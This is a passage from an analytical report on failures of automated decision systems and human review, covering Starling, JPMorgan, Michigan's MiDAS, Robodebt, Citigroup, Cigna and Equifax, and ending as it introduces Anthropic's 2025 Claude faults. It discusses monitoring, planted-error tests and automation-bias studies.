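Real alerts come in bursts, which makes long silences more likely than the formula predicts. If the Treasury adds someone with a common name, dozens of customers may match on the same day, with no further alerts for weeks. Starling's 14-day cycle would also have bunched alerts. A bank should therefore base λ on the number of bursts rather than the number of individual alerts.

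Choosing a value for λ is harder. Starling could not have relied on its own history, because the error was there from the start and that history showed only what the faulty system produced. The bank would have needed a figure from elsewhere, for instance from screening a sample of customers with a different tool.

Starling gained an average of about 1,600 customers a day between 2017 and 2023. At the 2023 rescreening's rate of one alert per 73 customers, a working system would have raised roughly 22 alerts a day from new customers alone. If each listed name produces the same number of false matches, a system using only 39 names would have raised about two a week.

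An alarm that goes off only when there are no alerts would not detect a system that raises two a week when it should raise more than 150. Comparing the actual number with the expected number would reveal the problem within a day or so. Firms can monitor a trained model's scores in a similar way.

On this estimate, even the faulty system should have raised about 60 alerts in the seven months when it raised none. The estimate may be wrong, for example because the 39 people have unusual names or because the corrected system accepts looser matches. Something else may also have broken in July 2022. The FCA attributes the lack of alerts to the 2017 misconfiguration but does not explain why the alerts stopped when they did.

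### JPMorgan's missing trading data

At JPMorgan, much of the order data that the bank was supposed to check for signs of market manipulation never reached its trade surveillance software. In June 2021, while adding a new exchange, the bank discovered gaps in the data from at least 30 trading venues, some dating back to 2014. On one US exchange, it had failed to check billions of order messages, more than 99% of the total.

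The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024), JPMorgan had not configured some data feeds properly. It reconciled its feeds every quarter, except those that came directly from exchanges, because it considered them a "golden source" that needed no testing. JPMorgan admitted these facts. Even perfect exchange records could have failed to reach the surveillance software.

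The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan a combined total of about $348.2 million (Federal Reserve, 2024). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission added a $200 million penalty but credited $100 million of the earlier payments against it. The OCC's *Consent Order* required automated reconciliation of order and trade data, and the OCC lifted it in March 2026. In a February 2024 filing quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan said that a nearly complete review of the missed data had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market.

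CFTC commissioner Johnson (2024) warned in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that even compliance programs that use AI may fail. A better model would not have closed JPMorgan's gaps, because no software can find manipulation in orders it never receives.

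## Michigan's unemployment system, 2013 to 2015: no reply treated as an admission of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that it had programmed to make a finding of fraud against anyone who had claimed unemployment benefits and did not answer a questionnaire within 10 or 14 days. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period and reversed about 70% of them.

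The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), ran on fixed rules and used no machine learning. The fullest account of how it worked is a December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

### From a mismatch to a debt

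MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had told the agency. When the two disagreed, it flagged the claim and issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence got an email telling them to check their online account, where they had to look for the questionnaire. They had 10 days to answer, while claimants who used paper mail had 14.

If a claimant did not answer, MiDAS found that they had knowingly misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant stated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake.

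The software usually made its findings at night, then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, with the higher rate for larger sums. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded payment with interest and arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to hand over the claimant's tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

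Staff could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but they applied the same decision rules as the software. The case record showed an employee's name, or the word "batch" if MiDAS had acted by itself. In the file of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, entries marked "batch" show that MiDAS closed cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings.

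### Averaging a quarter's pay

Some of the mismatches came from the way MiDAS calculated weekly income. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a claimant's right to benefits depended on what she earned each week. According to the court's 2018 opinion in the same case, reproduced in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, MiDAS spread the quarter's income evenly across every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them.

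Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first seven weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. She correctly reports no earnings for the remaining six weeks and receives $362 a week in benefits.

| | Weeks 1–7 | Weeks 8–13 | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weekly pay | $1,300 | $0 | $9,100 |
| Weekly pay after averaging | $700 | $700 | $9,100 |

MiDAS would attribute $700 of unreported pay to each of the six weeks she claimed benefits for. If that much pay made her ineligible, she would appear to have been overpaid 6 × $362, or $2,172. With a penalty of four times that amount, $8,688, she would owe $10,860 before interest, even though she had told the truth.

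Dividing a quarterly wage total by 13 gives the correct wage for every week only if the person's pay never changed, and people who claim unemployment benefits have usually just lost their pay. CSG Government Solutions, a consultant to the agency, had recommended averaging only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible earnings figures.

The agency's notice to another claimant, Khadija Cole, listed wages of $733.45 for every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. Cole had claimed benefits throughout that period, so her employer's figure may have reflected a real discrepancy. But identical amounts for 13 weeks suggest the software had calculated them, and they could not show which weeks she had earned the money in.

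### What a missing reply can mean

A guilty claimant might ignore the questionnaire, but an innocent one might also fail to reply because they never received it or did not realize what was at stake. The agency had replaced an older form with one that left out the facts behind the accusation and did not warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. CSG had advised the agency to make both points clearer.

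Many claimants also had little reason to expect a message. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. Because she did not reply, it found a year later that she had committed fraud. It demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters in her account unread because she was no longer seeking benefits.

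How strongly a missing reply suggests guilt depends on how often innocent people also fail to reply. If 100 of 1,000 flagged claimants committed fraud, and 80% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent don't answer, then 80 guilty people and 360 innocent people are silent. The probability of guilt is 18% among those 440 people, compared with 10% among all flagged claimants. That increase might justify a closer look, but a rule that declares all 440 guilty is wrong 82% of the time.

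The odds of guilt after a missing reply equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the guilty people's silence rate to the innocent people's, here 0.8/0.4, or 2. If a questionnaire goes to an account that nobody opens, guilty and innocent people are equally likely to be silent, so the ratio is 1 and the missing reply doesn't change the odds.

### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure comes from the agency's first review, published in December 2016, which found an error rate of 93% in about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017). The agency then widened the review to every unappealed fraud finding from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

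| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: decided by computer alone | About 22,000 | 93% |
| Full review: decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review: flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 40,195 cases probably include those in the first review, so the two counts should not be added together. The full review led to 43,928 reversals, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

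When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed a case, it withdrew the accusation of fraud, but the claimant had not always been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to deceive anyone. In others, the quarterly wages reported by the employer were for weeks in which the person had not claimed benefits. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, though it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

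The agency later withdrew thousands of findings even in cases that involved a person. Cases that went to an investigator had a lower reversal rate, but this does not prove that investigators prevented half the errors, because MiDAS may have referred a different kind of case to them.

The state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presented this as a 92% error rate for MiDAS as a whole. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the auditor's figure does not represent everyone accused of fraud. Appeals settled just 4,955 fraud cases over the whole period.

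The unappealed findings concerned 49,910 people, including those whose findings the agency confirmed. The agency did not publish how many people had findings reversed, but at the average of 1.26 cases per person, the 43,928 reversals would cover roughly 35,000 people.

### What the agency could see

Inside the agency, the pipeline appeared to work. Cases moved to "issue closed". MIRS News Service reported that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. A manager could have taken this as evidence that the state was catching more fraud.

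Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, later testified that she had not known of any "issues" with MiDAS beyond an occasional hiccup, according to the 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, available on FindLaw. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency had not followed his advice. The record does not show whether he gave that advice to Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both.

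Appeals could have provided outcome confirmation, because a judge looked at each case afresh. But the results came late because the backlog of all appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The auditor also found that inadequate notice had kept people from appealing in time, and people who did not know they had been accused could not dispute the accusation.

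The agency could have investigated a few closed cases at random. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a sample of five would have had a more than 99.99% chance (1 − 0.15^5) of including at least one wrong finding. On average, about four of the five would have been wrong.

Instead, staff eventually told Moffet-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often. In about August 2015, 22 months after the launch, she had its automatic fraud decisions switched off.

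### Proof of delivery

In two of the court cases, the post office returned letters to the agency. Several letters to Mendyk came back as undeliverable between December 2014 and October 2016. The agency kept collecting from her until July 2016, taking a total of $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Another claimant, Michelle Davison, was sent a notice in October 2014 that the post office returned the following month. When she phoned in December with a new address, the agency updated its records but did not resend the questionnaire. In January it again found that she had committed fraud.

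Returned mail is a negative receipt acknowledgment, and no rule required anyone at the agency to act on it. If a returned letter had stopped the process, the agency would have had to find Davison and restart the deadline for her reply. Mendyk would have had a chance to explain herself before more of her money went toward a debt that included $22,702 in penalties. She might still have owed the overpaid benefits, since she conceded that she had mistakenly misreported her wages. She later signed a court settlement admitting fraud.

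For online accounts, the agency could have required evidence that the claimant had opened the questionnaire. A log can show that someone opened a page, but only a reply can show that the claimant understood the accusation. Hyon Pak said that he had not known about the findings against him until 2016, although somebody, possibly his wife, had opened his account on the day the agency posted them.

A strict requirement for proof of delivery would also let a dishonest claimant avoid a fraud finding by never opening the agency's notices, so the agency needed a way to decide cases without a reply.

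### A second channel

Teddy Broe had received benefits in 2013. When the agency found him ineligible in July 2014, he missed the notices because they went to an online account he had stopped using. He explained this in a letter in April 2015, and the agency took his tax refunds the next month, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency reversed its decision in November and returned the money.

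A paper letter in 2014 might have prevented this, and it might also have reached Cahoo and Cole, who had both chosen email. It would not have helped Mendyk and Davison, whose paper letters were already going to their old addresses.

A second channel helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If the agency takes both addresses from a form the claimant filled in two years earlier, both may be out of date. The agency found Mendyk's tax refunds and wages, so the state probably had a more recent way to reach her than the address it was using.

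### Human review when nobody replies

If a person had reviewed the unanswered cases, silence would not have led automatically to a finding of fraud. The reviewer could have phoned the claimant, asked the employer which weeks the wages covered, or decided that there was an overpayment but no evidence of intent.

Spending an hour on each of the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone would have taken one person about 20 years of full-time work, or 11 full-time employees the whole 22 months. This estimate leaves out supervision and the long investigations that some cases need. The agency later had to review the cases anyway, and it refunded $20.8 million.

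Human review would have helped only if the reviewer had been free to reach a different answer. An examiner bound by MiDAS's rules would also have found fraud whenever a reply was missing. Sign-off on an automated denial also adds little if the person signing does not examine the case.

None of these three remedies would have helped Grant Bauserman, who needed a hard block on collection until someone had answered his protest. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested on time through its website. His protest went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, while the protest was still undecided, the agency took his tax refund. That September it read the information he had submitted, concluded that he had been eligible for all his benefits and declared its earlier findings "null and void".

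### The state's reasons and defense

Michigan commissioned MiDAS to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. According to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), the state wanted better customer service, more accurate data and better security. For fraud decisions, the aim was to "increase timeliness and quality", as quoted in Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. CSG proposed that an examiner review each decision the software recommended, but the agency did not adopt this safeguard.

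The agency's main defense was that claimants had received notices and could appeal, first to the agency, then to a judge and eventually to the courts. Claimants had also agreed to check their accounts and keep their addresses current. This defense is somewhat persuasive against Cahoo, who deleted the emails, but much less so as a justification for a rule that treated a missed email as deliberate deceit, with a penalty of four times the debt.

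In September 2015, an official at the US Department of Labor warned Moffet-Massey that a fraud decision requires a full investigation and that an automated system is not allowed to make one. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation that November.

The contractors blamed the agency. FAST Enterprises, which configured MiDAS, said it had followed the state's instructions, and agency witnesses confirmed that the state controlled the decision rules. The contractors also called automatic decision-making a "myth" and said MiDAS used no artificial intelligence. Separately, they argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases. The judge replied that artificial intelligence was not the issue, because the rules required the same result whether an employee or the software applied them.

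### Lawsuits and settlements

An early federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in an agreement in early 2017. Under the agreement, the state would send fraud decisions by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A new state law also barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification.

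Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015 for taking people's property without due process. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that he and Broe could seek damages from the state because no other adequate remedy existed. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that the vote was 4–3 and that about 40,000 workers could sue. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages under it. The court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The case never went to trial because the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

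The federal case brought by Cahoo and other claimants was less successful. In 2021 the district court found that the questionnaires did not adequately inform people that they were being accused of fraud, but it refused to let the plaintiffs represent a larger class and dismissed Pak's claim. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune from the suit. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices and offered them appeals months or years before it took anything from them, and no earlier case clearly established that this was unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the notices violated the Constitution, and the appeal did not cover whether the notices had arrived. Claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

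### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and also ran on rules rather than machine learning, made a similar error by averaging income over a longer period. The government took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. It asked people to explain any difference. If they did not reply, it could treat the average as their real income and demand repayment. A student who worked only in the summer could appear to have earned money all year.

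The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. In 2020 it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds, to settle a class action, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

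## Warnings and approvals passed without review: Citigroup in 2022 and Cigna's claim denials

Michigan's agency drew a conclusion from missing replies. Receiving a reply can also mislead, because a person can approve something without looking at it. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings and mistakenly sent orders to sell $196 billion of shares. At the US health insurer Cigna, doctors signed denials of patients' claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a 2023 news investigation. In both cases, the records showed that a person had approved the decision.

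Citigroup's software applied fixed limits and a trading schedule, and Cigna's compared medical codes with a list. The published accounts do not describe any machine learning in either case. But many pipelines that include trained models rely on the same safeguard, a person who has to approve what the software proposes.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published their findings on Citigroup in May 2024. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. Citigroup settled with both regulators.

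The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order-entry system accepted a size either in dollars or in units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth about $444 billion.

One field on the screen seemed to confirm the size. It normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price, but the price feed was unavailable and the system used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, went ahead. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader checked only this one. The software had turned missing data into a plausible number, as the image detector did when it scored unreadable files as 0.0.

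### What warned and what blocked

At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed the 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" and chose the second without scrolling down. The most important warning, that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. It did not show the basket's value, because the software lacked the market data to calculate it.

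A second, shorter pop-up then asked for final confirmation and gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The orders began to reach Citigroup's trading algorithm at 8:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both pop-ups in 40 seconds at most. To read every warning in that time, the trader would have had to read about 18 a second.

The table shows what each control did to the basket, in the FCA's rounded figures.

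| Control | Effect | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings in the first pop-up | None, because the trader overrode them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single stocks, above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Canceled 58 orders | 291 | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | None, because the trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Rejected 7 orders | 284 | $189 billion |
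| Automatic suspensions during trading | Paused 242 orders | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the entire order.

One of the automatic suspensions paused trading in a stock after its price moved 15%. The limit had been 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the limit again until after the incident. On May 2 the suspension paused eight orders, and it would have paused more at 5%.

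The trading algorithm limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 9:10:30, when the trader canceled the orders. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

### How long the monitoring staff took

The team that normally watched these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed monitoring over to another desk at 8:48. Within six seconds of the first orders, that desk's monitoring tool showed 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. According to the PRA, the tool also showed that all the orders came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. As the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause. They learned the order was Citigroup's own from a senior manager,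 after the trader had canceled it.

A second team monitored for signs of disorderly markets, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody answered, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 9:07, while checking a colleague's entry in the bank's risk system. The system should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, which would gain if shares rose, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing. This check was a form of outcome confirmation, because the risk system measured the desk's actual position and did not depend on the faulty field in the order-entry system. The algorithm had been selling about $100 million of shares a minute. At that pace, Citigroup would have sold roughly $2 billion more by the time of the 9:31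 email.

### What Citigroup knew beforehand

In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in the region checked whether traders had good reason to override soft warnings in this order-entry system. That November, a trader on the Delta One desk, where the 2022 error occurred, closed a pop-up that correctly described a problem with an order. The trader explained that this pop-up appeared often because of issues with market data and price limits. The loss was minor.

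A control at Citigroup had also failed silently in May 2021, when a software bug disabled a block on duplicate orders. The firm's systems generated more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The monitoring staff did not notice, because a disabled control raises no alerts, and the stock exchange spotted the problem instead.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. In a statement quoted in WealthBriefing's *Compliance Corner*, the bank described the cause as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". This description is accurate but omits that the trader who made the error was also the one who identified it. The PRA agreed that a typing error was the immediate cause but held that the bank's controls should have stopped the order.

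### Signing denials in batches

In many US states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it for medical reasons. In 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had signed such rejections without opening the patient's file. They relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous.

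The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments that it accepts for particular illnesses, and software compares each claim with the list. When a claim does not match, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who signs the denials electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

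Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing a small claim used to cost more than paying it, so Cigna paid such claims without review. PxDx let the company reject them just as cheaply. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

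ProPublica's figures show that the doctors could not have examined the cases, but not how many of the denials were wrong. The list could have been right about most claims, and Muney said it only identified claims that Cigna was entitled to reject. But doctors who sign denials without reading them cannot catch the list's errors.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test in 2021 because his physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

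Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and patients appealed those at the same rate, 30,000 patients would have lost money and Cigna would have heard from 1,500 of them.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the software automatically approves claims with correct diagnosis codes. It called the description of doctors denying claims without examining them "incorrect", but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

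Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023, and the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed the case. Cigna said it sends patients a separate letter for every PxDx denial, and three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. The judge accepted this as proof that PxDx had not decided their claims. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx, but offered no evidence.

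The judge let the other plaintiffs continue with part of the case. They said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News reported that, according to the judge, counting this promise as kept when "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

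By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing also mentions a parallel case in Connecticut and an earlier order setting the California trial for November 30, 2027. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

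UnitedHealth and Humana face similar suits over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool's developer, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, told staff in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimate. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a rule gives even a reviewer who reads every file carefully a reason to accept the tool's estimate.

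### Laws on physician review

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make the decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial and use independent judgment.

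California already required a licensed professional to make these denials, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely partly on that older rule. The new law is more specific about what the reviewer must consider, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Federal law also exempts many employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules, so a state law on physician review may not protect a worker whose employer pays the claims itself.

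### Experiments on people who review AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals even when other available information contradicts them, and the EU's AI Act names it as a risk in its rules on human oversight. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from receiving many warnings that need no action. It could plausibly explain the Citigroup trader's clicks, but the regulators do not report how often traders saw such long lists. Neither term fits Cigna's doctors well, because at 1.2 seconds per claim they had no chance to check the software, whether or not they trusted it.

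In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the other group averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial was small, but it suggests that training alone does not eliminate automation bias.

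In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved the estimates overall, but the team measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which experts gave up a correct first estimate for wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

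*Bias in the Loop*, a much larger 2025 experiment by Beck and colleagues, asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. This suggests that people disagree with software less often when disagreeing makes more work for them.

### Remedies and their costs

Citigroup could have shown the trader fewer warnings, but that might not have stopped the order. The basket the trader intended would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, far below the $50 million that triggered a soft warning, so a list of hundreds of warnings was a sign that something was wrong. A single line with the total value would have been easier to notice, but the second pop-up was that kind of message, and the trader accepted it within seconds. Shorter lists may also leave out real problems. The second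 monitoring team's filter, for example, removed almost all the alerts about suspended orders.

The evidence is much stronger for a hard block above a limit. A soft warning works only if the trader or AI agent receiving it decides to stop. The block on single stocks removed $248 billion from the basket even though the trader had chosen to proceed. Citigroup added a $4 billion block on whole baskets 11 days after the incident.

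A block sometimes stops a legitimate order. Suppose it delays a $58 million sale for ten minutes and the price falls by 0.1% meanwhile. The bank loses $58,000, so it would take more than 800 such delays to equal the $48 million loss. A block should also stop an order when the data needed to calculate the total is missing, so it will stop more legitimate orders on days when a data feed fails. Somebody other than the traders has to control the limit. In another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum size of price quotes and related settings about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval.

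At Citigroup, making the trader retype the intended dollar value would have been a better safeguard than asking for a typed reason, because people can paste the same reason every time. The software could then have compared "58 million" with its own total and blocked the basket. This would have taken a few seconds per basket and failed only if the trader had repeated the mistake or the software had used the faulty field as its total.

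Typing a reason for 20 seconds for each of the 300,000 denials would have taken Cigna's doctors almost 1,700 hours. The labeling experiment suggests that the extra work would also push doctors toward approving claims, including some that Cigna had good reason to reject. Requiring a reason only when doctors overruled the software would push them toward denial.

A second approver helps most when their mistakes have different causes from the first approver's, as with a second channel for Michigan's notices. A second approver who assumes the first has already checked adds nothing. At Citigroup, a second trader who looked at the total would probably have refused the order, but one who looked at the faulty field would have seen the same reassuring number. The bank would also have needed someone available on a public holiday, and traders would have had to wait for that person's approval on every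 large hedge. Cigna's doctors were already second approvers, since the software had made the first decision.

Cigna could instead set a minimum review time. Two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours over the two months, or about 30 full-time doctors. At $150 an hour, each review would cost $5, while Cigna expected to save $135 on each nerve-test denial. Patients would wait longer for a decision. A timer also can't show that the doctor read anything, and the pathology experiment gives no reason to expect that people with more time would follow wrong advice less often. A minimum time is useful mainly because it prevents doctors from signing in batches.

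Planted errors are seeded tests of whether reviewers look at what they approve. Cigna could mix 50 claims that it clearly ought to pay into those marked for denial, and count how many the doctor approves for payment. If a doctor who reads the claims catches at least 10% of such errors, the chance of missing all 50 is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A score of zero would be strong evidence that the doctor isn't reading the claims.

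At two minutes per claim, the test takes less than two hours of a doctor's time. Cigna would have to make the planted claims hard to recognize and withdraw them before any letter went out. Reviewers who expect planted errors may become too suspicious and overturn correct decisions, so the insurer should count those mistakes too.

The same method could have tested Citigroup's monitoring. A practice alert after the 8:48 handover would have shown whether the covering desk responded to alerts about the bank's own orders. The PRA found that Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. Planting an oversized basket in the live order-entry system would have been dangerous in 2022 because a trader who clicked through the warnings could have sent part of it to the market.

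## Wrong outputs from an outside supplier: Equifax in 2022 and Anthropic in 2025

A company that buys credit scores or AI-generated answers usually cannot see how the supplier produced them. For three weeks in 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sold lenders wrong scores for hundreds of thousands of Americans. In August and September 2025, three faults at the AI company Anthropic made its Claude models give some users worse answers. Most outputs were correct in both cases, and the wrong ones usually looked normal. Customers had already acted on wrong outputs before the suppliers explained what had happened.

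### A fixed date in Equifax's scores

Equifax holds data on most American adults and sells it to lenders, along with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. The scoring models, such as FICO's, use attributes that Equifax's software calculates from a person's credit history, like the age of the oldest account and the number of credit checks in the past month. Many of these attributes depend on the current date.

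On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that ran scoring models. According to the *Consent Order* that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issued in January 2025, the change put "test code" into the live system. The server then calculated some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one, so the models received wrong inputs. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

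The order does not give the fixed date, but a single wrong date could raise some scores and lower others. If the date was a year too early, a person whose first credit card was two years old would seem to have had it for only one, which would tend to lower the score. A credit check from last week would appear to be in the future, and if the software left it out, the score would tend to rise.

In a statement that August, Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people had a score shift of 25 points or more. The CFPB, citing Equifax's analysis, reported that scores had fallen by at least 25 points for 139,000 people and by at least 10 points for more than 600,000. The figures are consistent if Equifax's count includes scores that rose. In that case, up to about 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high, making them look like safer borrowers than they were.

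The two accounts also give different end dates. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* reports that Equifax fixed the error partly on April 6 and fully on April 8.

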